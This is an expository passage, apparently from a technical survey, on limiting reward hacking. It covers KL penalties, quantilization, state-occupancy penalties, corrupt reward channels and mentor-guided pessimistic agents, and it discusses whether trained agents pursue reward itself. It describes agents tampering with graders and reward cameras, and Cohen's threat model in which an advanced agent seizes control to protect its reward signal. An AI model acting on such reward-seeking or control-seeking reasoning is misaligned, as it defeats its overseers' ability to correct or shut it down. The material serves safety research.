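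A sandbox applies the same idea to the effects of actions and, like an isolated grader, works only if the software has no vulnerabilities. A list of permitted actions can also fail, because harmless actions can add up to a forbidden effect, as in Super Mario World. Removing actions can also block useful work. Taking away a coding agent's shell prevents it from using the shell to tamper with a grader, but also from running its own program to look for mistakes.

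Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, list some gentler ways to limit exploration. An agent might take only actions that probably let it return to its current state, or only actions that probably lead to states like those it has already seen. It might also explore in a simulator, as some driving agents do, so that a crash does no damage.

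Requiring that an agent always be able to return to its earlier state would keep a robot from driving off a roof, but it is a poor defence against tampering, since an agent can often edit a file and later change it back. The rule would also forbid useful but irreversible steps, such as sending a finished report. Training in a simulator protects the real world during training, but the agent may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

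### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models more often use a softer limit, the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$, a reference policy $\pi_0$ and possible outputs $y$, it is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that does this best:

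$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The odds between two outputs change by a factor of $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in their rewards.

A fairly small change in the penalty can turn tampering from rare to almost universal. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5, tampering earns 1, and the reference model tampers once in a million attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy tampers about once in 7,000 attempts. With $\beta = 0.05$, it tampers in about 2 per cent of attempts, and with $\beta = 0.02$ it almost always tampers.

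Designers may prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. Suppose the reference policy hacks with probability $p$, the new policy hacks with probability $h$, and the divergence is at most $K$ nats. Sorting all outputs into just two groups, hacks and everything else, can only lower the divergence, so

$$h \ln \frac{h}{p} + (1-h) \ln \frac{1-h}{1-p} \le K$$

The left side equals $h \ln \frac{1}{p} + (1-h) \ln \frac{1}{1-p}$ plus $h \ln h + (1-h)\ln(1-h)$. The term containing $1-p$ is never negative, and the last two terms together are never below $-\ln 2$. Therefore

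$$h \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln (1/p)}$$

| Reference policy's hacking rate | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 5 nats | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 82% | no protection |
| 1 in a million | 12% | 41% | 77% |
| 1 in a billion | 8% | 27% | 52% |

These are upper bounds on how often the new policy can hack. They are slightly loose. For a one-in-a-million exploit and a limit of 1 nat, solving the first inequality exactly gives a bound of 9.5 per cent. A policy that always hacks, but keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities of different hacks, has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million exploit this is 13.8 nats, so a limit of 13.8 nats allows the policy to hack every time.

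Making an exploit a thousand times rarer does little to improve the guarantee, which depends only on the logarithm of the exploit's rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction. The penalty implies a low hacking rate only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the bound on the divergence is small.

Wahi likewise argues that distance from the reference policy doesn't show which training methods are more vulnerable. A small change can make an exploit dominant if it is already fairly common in the reference policy, while a large change may be harmless if the grader remains accurate for the new behaviour.

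Best-of-$n$ selection returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from an unchanged model. Wahi cites a bound on its KL divergence from that model of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 nats for 16 samples. Under a KL limit of 1.8 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit could rise to as much as 18 per cent. But best-of-16 can return the exploit only if one of the 16 samples contains it, so the probability is at most 16 in a million.

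### Evidence from recent training methods

Some training methods periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. Each reset lets training multiply the odds by $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$ again, so $k$ rounds should lead to the same final policy as one round with the weaker penalty $\beta/k$. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), the reward model's scores roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets, so a developer can't judge a penalty from its strength alone. The paper attributes the difference to the course of optimisation, which the formula for the final policy leaves out.

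Improving the reward can also make the KL penalty less necessary. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a reward calibrated against a reference model. Without the KL penalty, the trained model still followed the constraints in its instructions better than the original model and largely maintained the quality of its responses. The reference model still influenced training through the reward.

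### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can make reward hacking rare and still fail to produce a useful policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed reward errors, where the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows.

Suppose the reward model overrates an output by more than $t$ points with probability $1/t^3$. If a policy raises the probability of an error above 1,000 points from one in a billion to 1 per cent, its average reward increases by more than 10 points, while its divergence from the reference model increases by only about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of an error above a million points to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10 points, but only about 0.0003 nats. With ever rarer and larger errors, the policy can increase its average reward by any amount with almost no divergence.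 Its outputs are otherwise those of the reference model, so their real quality hardly changes.

This is consistent with the bound on the hacking rate, because the policy hacks very rarely. But those rare hacks supply nearly all of the extra reward, so there is little incentive to improve anything else.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality. If true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can then raise it without limit. They examined two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random token sequences, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences that one of the models scored too highly. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

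That is moderately reassuring about those reward models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, and a test that returns only 0 or 1 is already capped. But a cap can itself be a mistake. A trading agent whose reward was capped for losses as well as gains would have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

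### When the reference is only an imitation

The reference policy for a language model is usually a network trained to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 1 per cent because it has too little evidence to rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

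The main theorem in the paper concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and favours simple ones. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Earlier observations can't distinguish the two, so if describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward while diverging from the imitator by at most about 13.9 nats over its whole lifetime, even if the person would have been horrified by this.

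More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Their theorem describes an idealised imitator that nobody could build, so they also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a trained agent played the teacher, earning reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the design of the agent's network limited its total divergence from that policy to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

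With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the grader scored this as neutral, at 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the budget, but once both sides were silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent.

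Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore look at the total divergence. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 20 nats over 2,000 tokens.

The experiment confirms that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but not the theorem's more worrying premise that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. The teacher's silence was also unhelpful rather than harmful.

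### Penalties on the states a policy reaches

An agent whose actions stay close to the reference policy's at every step can still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a simulation of insulin treatment in which the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step let patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

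Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which records how much of its time a policy spends in each state taking each action. In place of the KL divergence they recommend the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference. This penalises rare situations far more heavily. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in tampered states, a KL limit of 1 nat on the occupancy measure lets the new policy spend up to about 10 per cent of its time there. A chi-squared limit of 1 allows only about 0.1 per cent.

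Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a new policy earns more true reward than the reference policy if its gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Here $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards in situations that arise under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. With a divergence of 1, the gain must exceed 0.44 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, and 0.87 if it is 0.5. They also show that penalties based only on actions can almost never provide such a guarantee.

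The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations. Higher is better.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No limit | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

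Without a limit, all three policies hacked the proxy reward. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic already on the motorway could move faster. Either penalty prevented the worst results, but only the penalty on states and actions clearly improved on the reference policy in all three simulations.

The results somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't measure. The method also needs a second network to estimate how far the states have shifted, and that estimate can be wrong. Penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but not for agents that use tools over many turns, which are also the agents most likely to gain access to their own graders.

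### Choosing at random from the best fraction

Quantilization replaces the search for the best action with a random choice among good ones. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and samples from the top fraction $q$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

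A quantilizer keeps only a fraction $q$ of the base distribution and rescales it, so each surviving action becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, provided that harm is never negative. If the base distribution tampers once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ tampers at most once in 10,000. The bound holds even if tampering has the highest utility, and the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful.

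The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes at every step. With $q = 0.1$, a harmful sequence of six actions could become $10^6$ times as likely. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then they need a base distribution over plans and good samples from it. Quantilization also doesn't help if only harmful actions can earn high rewards, because the top fraction then consists mostly of harmful actions.

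In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when quantilization has the best guarantee. Suppose the proxy never underestimates performance and overestimates the demonstrators' performance by at most $k$ on average. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its proxy reward minus $k/q$, and no strategy limited to actions the demonstrators might take has a better guarantee. If the proxy can underestimate performance by any amount but overestimate it only up to a limit, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the better guarantee. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

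Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers outperformed the ordinary agent on all three tasks. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did much better on the hopping task than a network that imitated all of the human demonstrations, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than such networks. Much of their advantage over the ordinary agent may therefore come simply from imitating people.

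### When some states give false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses quantilization in a model that covers both gaming and tampering. In this model, a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

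Without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do well, because the observed rewards are equally consistent with the shower being corrupt and with every other state being corrupt. The paper proves that any policy's regret, the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best possible, is at least half the worst possible regret.

Suppose that at most $m$ of $N$ states are corrupt, high true rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximises observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible, because it may settle in a corrupt state. An agent that treats observed reward as evidence and maximises expected true reward can fail just as badly, because it cannot check which states are corrupt.

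A quantilizing agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, $\delta$ is about 0.97. Under the paper's assumption, at least 3.2 per cent of states have a true reward that high, so the agent picks a corrupt state at most about one time in 32. The average true reward is then at least about $0.97 \times 0.97 \approx 0.94$, out of a maximum of 1.

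Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with several good tiles that gave a reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning's observed reward averaged 0.92, but its true reward averaged 0.009. Three quantilizing agents had about the same observed reward, and their true rewards averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. Results varied widely between runs, because an agent that happened to choose the corrupt tile stayed there.

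This quantilizer explores at random until it has visited every state, including the corrupt ones, and restricts only where it settles afterwards. These visits are harmless if a corrupt state only gives a false reading, but they would be harmful if a single visit could permanently replace the reward function.

Better information can also solve the problem without limiting exploration. If the agent can learn a state's reward from other states, it can check readings against each other. When at most $m$ states are corrupt, a majority vote among more than $2m$ observing states always gives the true reward. One trustworthy state is also enough, such as a laboratory where a person carefully evaluates what the agent did elsewhere.

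### Pessimism and mentors

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids doing anything unprecedented. The agent keeps a set of models of the world that together account for, say, 95 per cent of its beliefs. It judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst, and chooses the plan with the best worst case.

An agent like this would explore very little, so it also has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do. It sometimes lets the mentor decide if that estimate is sufficiently higher than its own worst case, and always does if every plan has a worst case of zero.

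The safety proof uses a twin hypothesis, much like the proof about imitators. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until the event and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can count against this model before the event occurs. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, its worst-case estimate of the reward from causing the event is zero, so it does something else or asks the mentor. Uncertainty about unprecedented situations allowed the imitator to misbehave, but here it deters the agent from causing them.

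The designers don't have to describe the event. It could be a change to the reward function or an accident nobody has imagined, as long as checking whether it has happened isn't too hard computationally. The chance that the agent ever causes it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $\beta$ is now the share of beliefs that the set covers, $w$ is the initial probability of the true model, and $c$ is the twin's probability relative to the true model. If $w$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.999995. The 95 per cent in the earlier example would guarantee nothing.

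In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and can do better, while asking for help less and less. For example, if a mentor flips a coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The agent's weakness is that it treats unprecedented successes just like unprecedented disasters, so the mentor has to achieve any new kind of success first. The theorem also doesn't cover events that have already occurred, so if the mentor had ever edited the reward function, it would not protect against the agent doing the same. And the agent can run only in very simple settings, because it must reason about an enormous number of possible worlds.

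The 2024 paper on imitators proposes a related fix for the KL penalty. Its reference policy gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is among them, the reference never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, so an agent that stays close to the reference is at least as close to the person. The reference's probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the agent asks for help. How to approximate this with real neural networks is an open problem.

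### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter show why, in a world with irreversible mistakes, we can't let an agent explore until it has found the best strategy and deal with safety separately. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached by then.

Suppose such an agent had tried a course of action only 50 times. There is a computable world, identical to the real one so far, in which the fifty-first attempt leads to maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it must try again. The same reasoning applies after every attempt, so the agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often if the opportunity to try it keeps recurring. If one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, there is a 95 per cent chance that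 the agent will be destroyed within 3,000 attempts.

The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, every event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. Likewise, it eventually changes its reward function or loses the ability to. The assumption would fail if tampering offered nearly maximum reward forever, but an asymptotically optimal agent with lasting access to that option would still have to take it or find something equally rewarding.

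Like the convergence theorem for Q-learning, this result describes a limit that real training runs never approach. It still rules out a guarantee that designers might want, and it makes giving up on some options look sensible. In one of the paper's examples, one action reliably gives a reward of 0.5, while another might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward, and it weighs the probabilities, it puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at no more than 1 in 103. Trying again would lower its expected reward, so the agent stops and may miss something better. The paper proposes an agent that explores only by handing decisions to a mentor and is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

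### The price in good strategies

The bounds on hacking apply equally to excellent honest solutions. If the reference policy finds such a solution once in a million attempts, a limit of 1 nat lets the trained policy use it at most about 12 per cent of the time, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that a limit meant to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also restrict superhuman ability.

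In the pandemic simulation, the policy trained on the true reward scored about 9.6 points more than the reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the improvement was only 1.1 points, or about 11 per cent of that gain. For glucose control, the figure was about 86 per cent. The same kind of limit can therefore remove much more of the benefit of training in one task than in another.

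These limits work best when the reference policy already does the right thing fairly often. Suppose it produces a good honest plan once in 20 attempts and an exploit once in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.05$ can use the good plan almost every time and will use the exploit at most once in 50,000 attempts. A KL limit loose enough to permit constant use of the good plan, about 3 nats, guarantees only that the exploit is used in less than 27 per cent of attempts. If the good plan were as rare as the exploit, neither limit could restrict the exploit more than the good plan. The designers would then need more information, for example from a mentor, a more accurate grader or a second opinion from outside the corrupt state.

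## Whether trained agents seek reward itself

Limiting exploration changes which behaviour training can reinforce, but it doesn't determine what the trained agent is aiming at. Suppose two coding agents fix the same bug, pass the same tests and earn the same reward. One is trying to fix the bug, while the other is trying to satisfy the grader and fixes the bug because that is the easiest way to do so. Their training records could be identical, and a developer would see a difference only when satisfying the grader seemed to require something other than what the user wanted.

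### High reward without reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model during training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor watching a deployed system.

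An agent can earn a lot of reward, or hack its reward function, without seeking reward itself. The boat in CoastRunners only had to repeat a circle that training had reinforced. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests so that the test program skips them. If this is only a habit, the model will presumably keep marking tests even where skipping them earns no reward, whereas a reward-seeker would stop.

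Reward-seeking doesn't have to involve hacking either. If the grader is accurate, the best way to score highly is to do the task well, so a reward-seeker can behave exactly like a model with the goals its developers intended.

The definition doesn't specify why a model seeks reward. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that its developers don't modify it. It might also seek reward in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation, so it makes little sense to classify a whole model as a reward-seeker or not.

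Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" more strictly, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In Turner's example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and get no reward. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so the agent needs no explicit concept of reward. A model that cares what its grader thinks would therefore not be a reward optimizer if it cared more about finishing the task.

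### Turner's argument from the update rule

Suppose an engineer trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, and presses a button whenever it succeeds. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations.

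Later the robot learns how the button works and can predict that pressing it would lead to more button-pressing in future. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want that. Button presses have shaped its behaviour, but it has never acted in order to get one, so training has had no such motive to strengthen. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something an agent would enjoy.

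A toy policy makes the argument more precise. Suppose an agent decides whether to take an action, and the log-odds of taking it are

$$z = w_T x_T + w_R x_R$$

Here $x_T$ is how strongly the network represents that the action will complete the task, and $x_R$ is how strongly it represents that the grader will reward the action. The weights $w_T$ and $w_R$ determine how much each consideration affects the choice. The agent takes the action with probability $p = \sigma(z)$ and earns 1 if it does. The gradients of the expected reward are then

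$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_T} = p(1-p)\,x_T \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_R} = p(1-p)\,x_R$$

Both weights start at zero. If the network has no concept of a grader, $x_R$ is zero and $w_R$ never changes, however much reward the agent earns. If $x_T = 1$ and $x_R = 0.2$, $w_R$ grows to a fifth of $w_T$, and the grader contributes only 4 per cent as much to the decision as the task does. If both are 1, the weights grow equally, because the rewards don't indicate which consideration deserves credit. Real networks don't keep their motives in separate weights, but the example shows how an algorithm can maximise reward while training a policy that is indifferent to it.

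Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly don't think about it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Højmark and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. So an agent that is indifferent to reward may not care about the intended task either.

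Turner also rejects the idea that convergence theorems make wireheading inevitable. If the theorems applied to real agents, an agent would travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but no real agent explores that thoroughly.

Turner's argument therefore relies on limited exploration, which is also a separate safeguard. If the robot happened to press the button early in training, the update would make it more likely to do so again. Turner accepts this, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. By then, the robot should care about rubbish, and would avoid the button for much the same reason that some agents preserve their reward functions.

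The essay accepts that agents could seek reward. If an agent already acts partly because it expects reward, updates can strengthen that motive, and Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker desires for reward. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, although Turner thinks the main lessons apply more widely. They don't apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and explicitly plans to maximise reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead, but doubts that any real training process approaches it.

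### What pretraining changes

In 2022, Turner saw no more reason to expect an agent to start out thinking about reward than about the colour of the walls. If a robot always worked in a blue room, the thought "this will lead to a blue wall" would come before reward as reliably as "this will lead to reward".

That reply works for a robot with a randomly initialised network, but not for a language model, which has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. In the toy policy, this means $x_R$ starts above zero. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original argument had overlooked this, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than before. One reason is that a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may act on it.

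Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. On this view, what language models have done so far is almost all reward gaming, which is different from pursuing the reward signal. Under a test Turner has proposed, a reward optimizer must choose reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and must try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

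Turner counts the experiment by Denison and colleagues as support for his view, since their model rarely edited its reward code even when it could. This support is fairly weak. A model might leave the code alone because it hasn't noticed the opportunity, and counting edits would not detect a model that sought approval by ordinary means. The model's written reasoning may not show whether it seeks reward either. "To get higher reward, I should do this" could express a final aim, but it could also be a loose way of talking about doing well, or a phrase copied from text about AI.

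### Whether reward is the target by definition

The forum commenter who made the no-option argument rejects Turner's thesis outright. The commenter argues that people program reinforcement learning agents to maximise reward, so an agent that doesn't do this is not a reinforcement learning agent. In the commenter's view, such agents think about nothing but maximising reward.

This is a fair description of the algorithm. Turner answers that nothing in the policy-gradient formula requires the trained network to have reward as a goal. The disagreement is partly about the word "agent", which can mean either the whole training process or the network it produces.

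An example from a later forum discussion distinguishes seeking reward from repeating an action that was rewarded. A simple network with no inputs is trained with REINFORCE to choose the left of two levers, which gives reward. The engineers then stop training and swap the levers, so the left one no longer gives reward. The network keeps choosing the left lever because it learned only that action and, with no inputs, can't detect the change.

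Now suppose the engineers train a recurrent network, which has a memory, and give it its past rewards as input. During training they swap the levers many times. With its weights frozen, this network tries the old lever a few times after a swap, gets no reward, and switches to the other. It has learned to behave roughly as if it were calculating the probability of a swap. If the good lever gives a reward 70 per cent of the time, the bad one gives a reward 30 per cent of the time, and the odds of a recent swap are 1 to 50, each failure multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, so after five failures in a row a swap is more likely than not.

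The same model-free algorithm trained both networks, but only the recurrent one tracks reward. Restricting Turner's thesis to policy-gradient methods therefore doesn't rule out trained policies that pursue reward. Whether a policy does so depends heavily on what the network can observe and on whether training includes enough changes to make tracking reward worthwhile.

### Planners that investigate their own reward

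*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. People send the agent a large reward to tell it that something about the world is good. The agent may instead conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the problem with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and an agent receives it as reward. Even with this perfect measure, the agent has at least two explanations for its past rewards. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals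 the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched, so both models fit the data equally well.

The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives 1, the distal model is wrong. From then on, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on the value of the information. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1 per cent and plans to act for a million steps. It expects a reward of 0.9 per step from improving the world, or 1 per step from controlling the camera if the proximal model is right. Knowing the truth is worth about $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$ units of reward, while holding up the paper might lose the agent one or two. If the proximal model had a probability of one in a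 billion and the agent cared about only five more rewards, the test would be worth practically nothing.

The agent chooses this test deliberately, even if neither it nor any earlier policy has done anything similar. A low rate of tampering in past rollouts is therefore poor evidence that a planner will not tamper with its reward.

Designers can't easily solve the problem by telling the agent which rewards to ignore. If they press a button whenever a reward is false, those cases still fit a revised proximal model in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen accepts that enough corrections might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would dismiss it, and would like researchers to study this.

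The argument depends on six assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents, which Cohen reviews in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption | A case in which it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person | A narrow task that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | A pessimistic agent that avoids unprecedented actions |
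| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation that its designers intended | A chess program that only ever encounters chess positions |
| Testing the explanations costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
| With enough available actions, the agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | An agent sealed in with its operator until the task ends |
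| It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | Agents that never become that capable |

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper. From the last two, Cohen argues that the agent would try to take control of anything that could interfere with its goal. An agent trying to keep a "1" in the camera's view forever always has some reason to make this more certain, even if the chance of failure is already one in a million, and people might switch the agent off or move the camera. The argument applies only to agents that plan far ahead and are capable enough to succeed, and Cohen doesn't expect merely human-level systems to pose this danger.

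### Where Cohen and Turner disagree

Cohen considers it implausible that an agent could become extremely good at earning reward in general without trying to. To do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, an agent has to use its early attempts to work out what earns points and the rest to earn them. Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that finds this strategy useful in video games will find it useful elsewhere.

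The first half of this seems right, and the recurrent network with the two levers is a small working example. The second half is less certain. People also treat the score in an unfamiliar game as a sign of what to do, but they don't usually look for ways to control the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen answers that people have innate instincts as well as learned values, so they are a poor guide to agents that learn only from reward. That weakens Turner's comparison with people, but the argument from the update rule doesn't depend on that comparison.

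Cohen also finds the comparison with evolution unconvincing. Evolution is slow and can test a policy only in the real world. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could generate imaginary cases in which an agent's habits no longer earned reward, and correct those habits before such cases arose.

The two positions are closer than they look. Cohen told Hear This Idea that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. In Cohen's terms, Turner's robot is so biased towards the distal model that it never considers the alternative. The main question is whether training would give a capable, general agent such a bias. Cohen thinks it usually wouldn't, because an agent that dismisses reasonable hypotheses without evidence would make mistakes in other areas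 too. The essay gives only a 3 per cent chance that at least 90 per cent of very advanced agents, built without special precautions, would have this bias. That estimate is a deliberately optimistic personal judgement and isn't based on an experiment.

Language models fall between the two accounts. Their prompts don't normally include the numerical reward, which supports Turner's view. But prompts often contain test results or a user's reactions, and a model may treat these as evidence about what it should be doing. Cohen gives the example of an assistant that learns to aim for replies like "perfect, that's great". It could then try to produce those words by any available means, even though it never receives its reward as an input.

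### Agents that decide what not to try

Planning can also lead an agent away from a source of reward. One commenter on Turner's essay points out that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head, which would end the exploration, and taking cocaine many times, which would lead to addiction. A sensible designer would therefore build an agent that explores only when it wants to, with some foresight about the results. Such an agent can decide not to take cocaine for the same reason it can decide not to drop the anvil: it can foresee the result.

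The commenter imagines a model-based agent that keeps learning as it acts. Early in training, reward and task completion coincide, so the agent might come to want either or both. If it mostly wants to complete the task and later comes to understand how training works, it may avoid any situation in which the two diverge, because it can predict that a large reward for something else would change what it wants. The agent could therefore keep valuing the task even though the reward function never matched it perfectly.

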